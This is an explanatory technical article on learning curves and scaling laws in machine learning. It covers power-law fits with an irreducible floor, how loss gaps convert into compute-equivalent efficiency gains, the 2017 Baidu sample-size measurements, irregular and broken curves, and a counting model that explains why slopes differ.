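# Learning curves in machine learning and the measurement of algorithmic efficiency

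## What a learning curve is, and how it yields an efficiency figure

A learning curve is a graph of a learner's performance against its experience. In machine learning the vertical axis usually shows error, and the curve slopes downward because a program that learns from examples makes fewer mistakes on new cases as its training set grows, or as its developers use more computation to train it. Developers use these curves to forecast the performance of a large model that they can afford to train only once. They train a few small models, draw a line through the results and extend it to the large model. They can also use the curves to compare methods. If a new training method reaches the same error as an old one with half the computation, it is twice as efficient. Most published figures for the pace of algorithmic progress in AI (better methods, as opposed to more hardware) come from more elaborate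 versions of this comparison.

Learning curves are older than computers. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how many repetitions it took to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) recounts that in 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the first use of the term for learning machines to 1957. It also points out that a machine learner has to handle cases that were not in its training set, whereas Ebbinghaus aimed to recite exactly the syllables on the list.

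### Loss, risk and the part that stays

A loss function puts a number on how wrong a single prediction is. For a predicted quantity it might be the squared difference from the true value; for a predicted category, 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected risk is the average of that number over all the new cases the data source could produce, each weighted by how often it comes up. For a predictor $h$, inputs $x$, correct outputs $y$, a loss function $\ell$ and a source with distribution $P$:

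$$R(h) = \int \ell(y, h(x))\, dP(x, y)$$

Researchers cannot compute the expected risk because they don't know $P$. They estimate it by averaging the loss function over data kept out of training, and they call the result the loss. Averaging over the training examples would give too low an estimate, since training has fitted the model to them.

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

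$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is log 4, which is 2 bits with logarithms to base 2 or 1.39 "nats" with natural logarithms. The model's perplexity is the number inside the logarithm, 4, which means its uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent measures. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives a more concrete interpretation, in which the loss in bits, summed over a long text, is almost exactly the size of the file into which the model's predictions could compress that text.

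Loss figures are comparable only on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's record of 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed held-out dataset from the company's own code. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also matters. One that makes longer tokens leaves fewer of them to predict, each one harder, so the average loss per token rises even if the model needs the same number of bits for the whole page. The loss also covers only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the raw predictor to solve problems and act as an assistant.

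Even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are possible, and no amount of training settles which one a given writer chose. The lowest expected risk that any predictor could attain is the Bayes risk, $R^*$, and whatever a real model has above it is its excess risk. The excess has two sources, which Novikov separates by bringing in the best predictor available within the class of models under consideration. If $R_H$ is the risk of that best available predictor and $h_n$ is the model that training on $n$ examples actually produced, then

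$$R(h_n) - R^* = (R_H - R^*) + (R(h_n) - R_H)$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the class of models doesn't contain the truth. The second is the estimation error, which arises from having seen only $n$ examples. Say someone fits a straight line to noisy points that follow a gentle bend. The noise alone causes an average squared error of 1.0, the best possible straight line has an error of 1.5, and the line fitted to twenty points has an error of 1.7. The excess risk is 0.7, of which 0.5 is approximation error and 0.2 is estimation error. More points will gradually remove the estimation error, but only a more flexible kind of model can reduce the approximation error.

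### Three curves with one name

The sample-size curve plots expected risk against the number of training examples. The learning algorithm and the source of the data stay the same throughout, and every point on the curve is a fresh model. Strictly it is an average over many possible training sets of each size, because one lucky or unlucky set can put a point well off the line:

$$\bar{R}_n = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right]$$

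where $S_n$ is a random training set of $n$ examples and $A(S_n)$ is the model that algorithm $A$ makes from it. Viering and Loog add a practical warning about hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training starts. The best settings can depend strongly on $n$, so someone who tunes them once and leaves them alone will draw a curve that is worse than it should be.

Many people who work on neural networks use "learning curve" differently, for a plot of the loss against the number of steps in a single training run. Frank Rosenblatt did so in 1958 in his work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Viering and Loog call this the training curve. The dataset, model and settings stay constant during the run, and in Novikov's account the curve reflects progress in completing a calculation, not a reduction in ignorance of the world. Steps are also an inconsistent unit, since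 one step may process a hundred examples or a million.

The compute curve plots the lowest loss that a method can reach against the amount of computation spent on training. The architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model after each step) and the kind of data stay fixed. The size of the model and the amount of data vary, and the curve uses the combination that gives the lowest loss for each compute budget. In practice, researchers train models of many sizes, plot their training curves together and keep the lower edge, which is the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built their compute curves this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, because stopping a run too early can distort the lower edge but continuing it too long cannot.

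The unit on the horizontal axis is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

with $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six breaks down roughly into two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This counts arithmetic and nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, a technique that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, and so earns no credit at all on a compute curve.

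Novikov advises that a claim about the shape of "the" learning curve means nothing until the speaker names the horizontal axis. Under textbook conditions, the training curve falls exponentially, by the same fraction at every step, while the sample-size curve for the same problem may fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of examples.

### The power law and its floor

The formula that researchers most often fit, to sample-size curves and compute curves alike, is

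$$L = E + A x^{-b}$$

where $x$ is the number of examples or the compute. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the floor. The rest, $A x^{-b}$, is the reducible loss, with $A$ setting its level and $b$ how fast it falls. Move $E$ to the other side and take logarithms:

$$\log(L - E) = \log A - b \log x$$

On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this equation gives a straight line along which the reducible loss falls with steepness $b$, so $b$ is called the slope. Multiplying $x$ by a given factor therefore always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, wherever on the curve one starts. The version of this property that holds only in the limit is called regular variation.

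The total loss does not follow a straight line on log-log axes, because the floor stays constant while the reducible loss shrinks. For example, a hypothetical compute curve might have a floor of 2, a slope of 0.15 and a reducible loss of 2 at 10^18 FLOP. Using a hundred times more compute would roughly halve the reducible loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
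| 10^18 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10^22 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10^24 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The reducible loss halves every time, while the total loss drops by 25%, then 17%, then 10%. The steepness of the total loss is $b$ multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. As that share shrinks, the steepness falls from 0.075 at the top of the table to less than 0.02 at the bottom. Anyone who forgot the floor might wrongly conclude that the method was becoming less effective.

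The components of the floor depend on the curve. On a sample-size curve for a model of fixed size, the floor is the Bayes risk plus the approximation error, since more data cannot make a small model more flexible. On a compute curve, the model grows with the budget, so the approximation error shrinks along with the estimation error, and the floor should be only the unpredictability of the text itself. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the floor this way, as a quantity that varies between datasets but should be the same for every model. They use a floor of 1.9 for their own data and list other groups' estimates, fitted on various collections of web text, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. These values are extrapolations of the fitted curves to infinite compute, not direct observations.

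The formula is an empirical regularity with exceptions. Viering and Loog found in their review that learning curves are "surprisingly diverse", that exponentials sometimes fit better than power laws, and that some learners get worse with more data. They also recommend testing a fitted curve on points not used in the fit.

### From a gap in loss to a factor in compute

Suppose an old method and a new one each have a compute curve. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f(C)$ such that the old method with compute $C$ and the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ reach the same loss. If $f(C)$ is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. Dividing compute by 4 moves a point a fixed distance to the left on a logarithmic axis, so if the gain is the same at every budget, the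 new curve is the old one shifted left. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses this picture to explain software progress and notes that it assumes the two curves are parallel. If they are not, the gain changes with scale, and a single number describes it at only one budget.

An earlier definition starts from the new method's compute instead of the old method's. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools. For an improved model trained with compute $C$, they estimate the larger amount $C'$ that an unimproved model would need to match it. The gain is $C'/C$, which is the same function as before, evaluated at the old method's larger budget, so $C'/C = f(C')$. The two definitions give the same number when the curves are parallel.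 Often there is not enough data to find $C'$, but a lower bound is easier to get. If an improved model beats an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the gain is at least five. If the old method levels off at a loss above what the new one achieves, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the gain at that level is undefined.

The definitions ask for a difference in compute. Experiments often deliver a difference in loss: someone trains both methods on the same budget and the new one comes out a little lower. The slope converts one into the other. Say the new method has 10% less reducible loss. To match it, the old method needs $k$ times the compute, where

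$$A(kC)^{-b} = 0.9 \, A C^{-b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 0.9^{-1/b}$$

For the same improvement in loss, $k$ is 2.0 if the slope is 0.15 and 8.2 if it is 0.05, so one method is said to double efficiency and the other to increase it about eightfold. On the graph, the new line lies the same small distance below the old one in both cases, but you have to move much further right along a shallow line before the loss drops by that distance.

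| Cut in reducible loss at equal compute | Slope 0.15 | Slope 0.10 | Slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 10% | 2.0× | 2.9× | 8.2× |
| 20% | 4.4× | 9.3× | 87× |

Slopes do differ by about this much. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.067 and 0.093 for two architectures and cite 0.154 from another group, which used a different tokenizer and different data. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from a loss comparison is therefore only as reliable as the slope used, and an error in the slope distorts the gain most when the curve is shallow and the improvement is large.

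The floor is a second source of trouble. Imagine a model with a loss of 2.50 and a new method that brings it to 2.45. If the floor is 2.0, the reducible loss has gone from 0.50 to 0.45, a cut of 10%, and with a slope of 0.15 the gain is 2.0. If the floor is 1.7, the reducible loss has gone from 0.80 to 0.75 and the gain is only 1.5. (A different floor would also change the fitted slope somewhat, so the real effect may be larger or smaller.)

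Readers can also easily mistake a percentage of the total loss for a percentage of the reducible loss. At the bottom of the invented curve above, where the total loss is 2.25, cutting the reducible loss by 10% lowers the total to 2.225. This reduces the total by only about 1%, but it is equivalent to doubling the compute. Cutting the total by 10% would remove 90% of the remaining reducible loss, and the old method would need about 4.6 million times the compute to match that.

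### Effective compute and yearly rates

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method four times as efficient as the reference counts as 4 × 10^24 effective FLOP, because the reference method would have needed that much compute for the same result. If training compute triples in a year and methods become twice as efficient, effective compute goes up sixfold.

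*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional model as capability = $A \times T$, where $T$ is the training compute and $A$ is the state of the algorithms. (This $A$ is unrelated to the constant in the power law.) The paper compares $A$ to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Because a residual includes whatever the analyst did not count, $A$ also includes the effects of better training data and any errors in the compute estimates.

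The efficiency figure also depends on the level of performance at which models are matched. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) thought of effective compute in terms of the newest capabilities, comparing the compute needed to train the models of 2018 with what it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they could do the same things. Nobody had scaled up the 2012 models that far, so any such figure involves a guess about where their curve would have gone. Matching at an old level of performance avoids the guess, but it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for something AI could already do. In *GATE*, a model of the economics of automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that effective compute does not separate these two kinds of progress, and that it ignores whether a calculation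 can be split across many chips or has to happen in sequence. They still use it as a simplification they consider useful.

Published estimates usually give the speed of efficiency improvement, in one of several notations. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every $h$ months, efficiency grows by a factor of $2^{12/h}$ a year. Halving every 8 months, for example, is a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or 2.83, a year. Some economic models instead use a continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a halving time of 8.4 months into a rate of 0.99 per year. That rate is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2.69, not to growth of 99% (a factor of 1.99).

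| Compute needed halves every | Factor per year | Continuous rate per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.00 | 1.39 | about 1,050,000 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 1.04 | about 33,000 |
| 8.4 months | 2.69 | 0.99 | about 20,000 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.35 | 32 |

The last row shows the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. Small differences in the halving time have a large effect over a decade. Shortening it from 8.4 months to 8, for example, raises the total by more than half.

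Estimated rates of algorithmic progress also depend on the slope of the learning curve. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fit a statistical model in which performance improves with both compute and calendar year. They calculate the doubling time of effective compute by dividing the compute effect by the yearly effect and multiplying by the logarithm of 2. The same calculation works for a loss curve. If better methods cut the reducible loss at a fixed compute budget by 10% every year, effective compute doubles about every 12 months when the slope is 0.15 and about every 4 months when it is 0.05.

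## Error against number of training examples: the 2017 Baidu measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published the first large collection of sample-size curves for deep neural networks. Earlier experiments had each covered a single application, but the Baidu team applied one procedure to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, added up across all the chips.

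### How they drew the curves

For each task, the team took one or more of the best published architectures and a large training set. They shuffled the data so that any subset would resemble the whole, then took subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They scored every model for a task on the same held-out data.

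They also had to choose the size of each model, because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. One of their speech networks, with 1.7 million parameters, stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and another with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. So the team searched for the best model size for each subset of the training data. On the smallest subset, they tried many combinations of depth and width and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They used its size to guess a range for the next subset, searched again, and repeated this for each larger subset, usually tuning the batch size and learning rate as well. They mostly switched off regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that stop a network from fitting its training set too closely), so that size alone would determine capacity.

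Each point on the curve therefore shows the error of the best of many models. The best model size grew more slowly than the dataset. For most of the word-level language models, it grew as roughly the 0.69th power of the dataset size, so ten times the text required about five times as many parameters.

### The slopes

Hestness and colleagues fitted a power law to each curve. The slope $b$ is their exponent without its minus sign. If the error falls as $n^{-b}$, halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times the data. The last column below gives this multiple, calculated from their exponents.

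| Task | Largest training set | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4.5 million sequences | wrong tokens | -0.128 | about 225× |
| Language modelling, words | 40% of the Billion Word dataset | loss | -0.066 to -0.070 | 20,000× to 36,000× |
| Language modelling, characters | 4% of the same dataset | loss | -0.094 | about 1,600× |
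| Image classification | 800 images in each of 1,000 classes | wrong first guesses | -0.309 | about 9× |
| Image classification | the same | loss | -0.350 | about 7× |
| Speech recognition | 11,940 hours of audio | wrong characters | -0.296 to -0.299 | about 10× |

Error fell as a power law in the number of training examples, as expected, but surprisingly slowly. Most theory of the time predicted exponents of -0.5 or -1, at which four times or twice the data would halve the error. According to the paper's summary, the measured exponents lay between -0.07 and -0.35, so halving the error takes about 7 times the data in the best case and about 20,000 times in the worst.

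That summary omits one exponent, -0.488, which is close to the theoretical -0.5. The team measured it by counting an image as correctly classified if the right answer was among the network's five best guesses. The same kind of networks and the same images gave -0.309 when only the first guess counted. The exponent depends on how mistakes are counted as well as on the task, so comparisons between rows of the table are rather loose.

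The exponents in the table also come from a formula with no term for irreducible loss, so they understate how steeply the reducible loss falls. If half of a language model's loss were irreducible, a measured slope of 0.07 would mean a slope of about 0.14 for the reducible part, and no amount of data would halve the total. The 20,000-fold figure therefore describes the fitted line, and the real curve may well flatten before the loss halves.

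The translation results give some sense of how much the choice of formula affects the exponent. For two networks of fixed size, the team included a constant for the level where the curve flattens, and the exponents were -0.36 and -0.30. For the curve of best-sized models, fitted without a constant, the exponent was -0.128. Model size changed along with the formula, so the constant may not explain the whole gap. Viering and Loog also cite a later study that fitted a power law with such a constant to error rates and found exponents of -0.3 and -0.7.

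### Guessing, power law, plateau

Hestness and colleagues divide a typical curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the network has too few examples to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed there until they had about 25 images per class, with an error rate near the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. In the power-law region, each new example helps, and the curve is straight on logarithmic axes. In the irreducible-error region, the curve levels off because of unpredictability in the data and flaws such as wrongly labelled examples.

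The Baidu team saw that last region only in toy problems, never in a real application. The points for their largest subsets did drift above the straight line, which they attributed to networks running out of capacity and becoming harder to train. When the word models began to drift at 10% of the Billion Word dataset, and the character models at 2%, the team tuned them further, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed a significant part of the gap.

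This is a sensible way to find a badly configured network. It is a weaker test of the power law, because searching harder wherever a point misses the line will bring the points nearer the line. Viering and Loog similarly object that the power law appears only after heavy tuning at each training set size, and that the team neither tried rival formulas nor analysed how well the power law fitted. They call the power law only "a good candidate".

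The boundary of the guessing region can also move. Networks with poor initial weights or optimiser settings sometimes stayed at guessing level on datasets large enough for a better-configured network to learn from.

### Better architectures moved the curve down

Within each domain, changing the network or the optimiser barely affected the slope. The word models were LSTMs (networks that read text in order and carry a memory forward) with two or four layers, and recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different structure. All had nearly the same exponent, even though the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one. For the character models, replacing plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% at every dataset size.

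Because the two lines are parallel, with a slope of about 0.094, that 5% is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much data whether the dataset is large or small. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets, provided the models were already doing better than guessing, and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

If the slopes differ, however, the lines cross and the ranking reverses. The evidence for equal slopes came from a few pairs of networks per domain, none of them a transformer, the architecture that language models use today. Gundlach and colleagues later measured different slopes for two architectures on compute curves. Outside deep learning, crossings are common. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear method, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic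 regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones.

### Curves of other shapes

Some learning curves aren't power laws. In one study that Viering and Loog review, researchers trained decision trees on 121 datasets and could fit some standard formula well in 86 cases. An exponential fitted best in 64 of these and a power law with a floor in 13. The researchers only checked the fit to points already on the curve, so the results don't show which formula would predict new points better.

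Other curves go up with more data. The simplest example in the review is a learner that estimates the bias of a coin and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. Before seeing any data, it gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin is fair, that is the best possible prediction, with a loss of 0.693 nats. After one flip, the learner changes the probability to one third or two thirds, and its expected loss rises to 0.752. After many more flips, the expected loss falls back toward 0.693.

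Peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as training examples are added, is a more practical problem. In some linear classifiers, the peak comes when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of input features. There are then barely enough examples to determine the coefficients, so small errors in the data change them greatly, and more examples make them more stable. Well-tuned regularisation can remove the peak. In deep networks, researchers call the same pattern double descent.

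Dipping is worse, because the error rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. It can happen when the class of models doesn't contain the true model and the learner minimises something other than the error being plotted. Classifiers usually minimise a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate is hard to optimise. The model with the best substitute score may then make more mistakes than another model in the class. The learner sometimes picks the more accurate model by luck when the sample is small, but reliably picks the less accurate one when the sample is large.

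Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common all this is in *LCDB 1.1*, the current version of the Learning Curves Database. They ran 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets of tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. They increased the training set by about 9% at a time and trained 25 times at each size. For each curve, they found the largest rise between any two sizes and tested whether chance could explain it. They also tested for violations of convexity, the property that extra data brings diminishing returns.

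On a curated set of 72 datasets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved in at least one of these ways. Significant rises appeared in 11.1% of curves and 10.3% were not convex, with considerable overlap. Peaking occurred in 4.4% of all curves and dipping in 7.1%. The tests would flag at most 5% of curves by chance, so noise cannot explain the total. The same tests flagged only 8.1% of the curves in the previous version of the database, which had a coarser grid of training sizes.

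The trouble is concentrated in a few algorithms:

| Algorithm | Share of curves that misbehave |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The neural network's 27.9% is only weak evidence against the Baidu result, because the two experiments differ. Yan and colleagues used default settings at every training size, whereas Hestness and colleagues tuned theirs. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range, a routine step, largely fixed the neural network's curves, though it did little for most other algorithms. Convexity is also a demanding standard, which the Baidu image curve itself violates because it stays flat at guessing level and then drops. The database is good evidence that a curve's shape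 needs checking, but it provides little evidence about how often large, well-tuned networks produce ill-behaved curves.

### Power laws that break

One response to irregular curves is a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one from astrophysics in which the slope changes at one or more "breaks". With a single break, and in the notation of the previous section, it is

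$$L = E + A x^{-b_0}\left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-b_1 f}$$

Here $d$ is the position of the break. When $x$ is far below $d$, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with slope $b_0$. When $x$ is far above $d$, the bracket contributes a factor of about $(x/d)^{-b_1}$, so the slope becomes $b_0 + b_1$. The constant $f$ sets how gradual the change is. With $b_0 = 0$ the curve starts flat, and the formula reproduces all three Baidu regions. If $b_1$ is negative and larger in size than $b_0$, the curve rises after the break, and a second break can bring it down again, as in double descent.

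Suppose a learning curve breaks at 1,000 examples, with a slope of 0.1 before the break and 0.4 after it. Someone with data only up to 1,000 examples would predict that using 100 times as much data would cut the reducible loss to 63% of its value, but it would fall to 16%.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the smaller-scale points of real curves and predicting the larger-scale ones. Compared with four simpler formulas on a public benchmark, it gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The table shows four of the cases, all for curves plotted against dataset size. The errors are root-mean-square differences in the logarithm, which approximate percentage errors.

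| What they forecast | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error of a large residual network, given 10 labelled images per class | 12.7% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Caltech101 error of an MLP-Mixer network, given 10 labelled images per class | 13.5% | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Loss of a translation model (6 encoder and 6 decoder layers) | 26.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
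| Loss of a language model with 1.07 billion parameters | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

In the first two rows, a network trained on a growing general collection of images had to learn a new task from a few labelled examples. A plain power law forecast this performance badly, and on Caltech101 a broken power law did even worse. For the language model, a plain power law with a floor predicted the loss to within 0.2% over the range of this test, and leaving out the floor made the error ten times larger.

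The broken law is flexible, but with one break it has six constants to estimate, compared with three for a power law with a floor. With enough breaks, it could fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of points may not be enough to determine its constants.

### Forecasting from small samples

No formula can predict a sharp break from points that lie well before it. Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its curve turned sharply downward at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging over more than 1,000 training runs at each size, they could forecast the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to about 415.

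Curves that rise cause similar failures. Turan (2026), in *Learning Curves with Little Data*, fitted power laws with a floor to the early points of curves that later dipped, peaked or zigzagged, and got unreasonable forecasts for all of them. Turan considers extrapolating such curves an open problem. Yan and colleagues found that a power-law formula describes them poorly even after the fact, with a typical squared error more than ten times larger on curves that rise somewhere than on curves that only fall.

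Even when a learning curve is well behaved, its floor, the irreducible loss, still has to be estimated. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that laws fitted to small models extrapolated successfully across a factor of ten. Beyond that the forecasts diverged, although each was based on 128 training runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. At large scale most of the reducible loss is gone, so the forecast is little more than an estimate of the floor. Points from the steep part of the curve contain hardly any information about the floor, so an apparent difference between two methods in such a forecast may be only sampling error.

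Results from applied work are mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that in chest X-ray classification, the slope of the fitted curve at about 50 examples correlated strongly with final performance. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of methods for medical prediction, says that the accuracy of extrapolation varies, and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere. In computer vision, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) found that a piecewise power law was, on average, more accurate than a single power law at extrapolating from a few examples per class to many.

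People who collect data often want to forecast the reverse, the number of examples needed to reach a given error. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) found that this is harder across a broad class of vision tasks, because a formula that predicts performance well can still give a poor estimate of the data required. Small mistakes in the forecast of the error cause larger mistakes in that estimate when the slope is shallow. If the forecast is 5% too low, the estimate of the data needed is too low by a factor of about 1.15 when the slope is 0.35, and by a factor of 2 when it is 0.07. The paper's remedy is to apply a correction factor tuned on other datasets and to collect the data in several rounds, refitting the curve after each.

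## Why slopes differ: a counting model of rare situations

The Baidu slopes differ widely between tasks, and nearly all are well below what most theory predicted. A very simple model, in which the slope depends only on how often rare situations come up, can produce any slope between 0 and 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, designed it as the simplest learner that could have such curves. Novikov derived the same formula from a general theory of experience, and notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had reached it independently.

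### A learner that only remembers

Suppose a learner has to classify words. Each possible situation (here, a word) has a rank $k$, with 1 the most common, and one correct answer that never changes. Each training example is an independent draw, and situation $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$. The learner stores each example, repeats the stored answer when the situation recurs, and fails when the situation is new.

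The chance that one example misses situation $k$ is $1 - p_k$, so the chance that $n$ examples all miss it is $(1 - p_k)^n$. The learner fails on the next case if that case is situation $k$ and none of the $n$ training examples was. Adding this up over all situations gives the expected error:

$$x(n) = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)^n$$

Take the simplest environment first, with $K$ situations that are all equally likely. Every $p_k$ is $1/K$, and the $K$ identical terms add up to

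$$x(n) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/K}$$

This is an exponential curve. With 1,000 situations, the error is 37% after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

Now let the frequencies fall as a power of the rank, a pattern called a Zipf distribution:

$$p_k = c\,k^{-(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\beta$ is positive and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $n$ examples, the learner has almost certainly met any situation with an expected count $np_k$ well above 1, and has almost certainly not met one with an expected count well below 1. The boundary lies at the rank $k^*$ where the expected count is exactly 1:

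$$n\,c\,(k^*)^{-(1+\beta)} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k^* = (cn)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The error is roughly the total probability of everything beyond that rank:

$$x(n) \approx \int_{k^*}^{\infty} c\,k^{-(1+\beta)}\,dk = \frac{c}{\beta}(k^*)^{-\beta} = \frac{c^{1/(1+\beta)}}{\beta}\, n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

So the learning curve is a power law with slope $b = \beta/(1+\beta)$.

The sharp boundary is crude, since a situation with an expected count of 1 may or may not have turned up. Novikov's proof avoids it by replacing $(1-p_k)^n$ with $e^{-np_k}$, which is accurate for rare situations, and the sum with an integral. Substituting the expected count $u = cn\,k^{-(1+\beta)}$ for the rank then gives

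$$x(n) \approx \frac{(cn)^{1/(1+\beta)}}{(1+\beta)\,n}\int_0^\infty u^{-1/(1+\beta)} e^{-u}\,du = \frac{c^{1/(1+\beta)}}{1+\beta}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right) n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

The integral is a value of the gamma function $\Gamma$ and doesn't depend on $n$, so the slope is the same as before and only the constant has changed. If $\beta = 1$, for example, frequencies fall as the inverse square of the rank and the slope is 1/2. The error is then about 0.69% after 10,000 examples and 0.069% after a million. More data still helps, but the situations left to learn are rarer, so they take longer to appear and come up less often afterward.

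Making the frequencies fall more steeply brings the slope closer to 1 but never beyond it. Hutter shows that even frequencies that fall exponentially with rank give an error of about $1/n$. The error can keep falling faster than $1/n$ only if the list of situations is finite. A finite list has a rarest situation, and once the learner has probably met it, the error drops exponentially.

Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard collection, found that their frequencies were very close to a Zipf distribution, and calculated the learning curve for a learner classifying those words. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well over a moderate range. With more examples, the error fell faster than the power law predicted because the book has a finite vocabulary.

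In Hutter's analysis, noise in the answers adds two terms to the $n^{-b}$ loss, one irreducible and one that falls as $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1}$, depending on the loss function. If $b$ is below 1/2, the rare situations eventually account for most of the reducible loss. Equally likely situations no longer give an exponential curve, because the learner has to average out the noise as well as meet every situation once.

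### Reading frequencies from a slope

Inverting the formula gives $\beta = b/(1-b)$. The table applies this to three of the Baidu slopes. Its last column shows how often the next case would fall outside the million most common situations.

| Measured slope | Task | Frequency falls with rank as | Cases outside the top million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Language modelling, words | $k^{-1.08}$ | 34% |
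| 0.128 | Translation | $k^{-1.15}$ | 12% |
| 0.35 | Image classification (loss) | $k^{-1.54}$ | 0.04% |

For language this looks about right, since word frequencies are roughly inversely proportional to rank. But the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model predicts words in context. Its "situations" are therefore not single words, and nobody has a list of them from which to count frequencies. The inferred frequencies are also sensitive to the irreducible loss, which the Baidu fits left out. If half the loss were irreducible, the slope would be 0.14 and the 34% in the table would drop to about 10%.

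### Curves that are only nearly power laws

Real frequencies don't follow an exact power of the rank, and real learning curves don't follow an exact power of $n$. Regular variation makes "nearly a power law" precise. A function $f$ is regularly varying with slope $b$ if, for every positive factor $m$,

$$\frac{f(mn)}{f(n)} \to m^{-b} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

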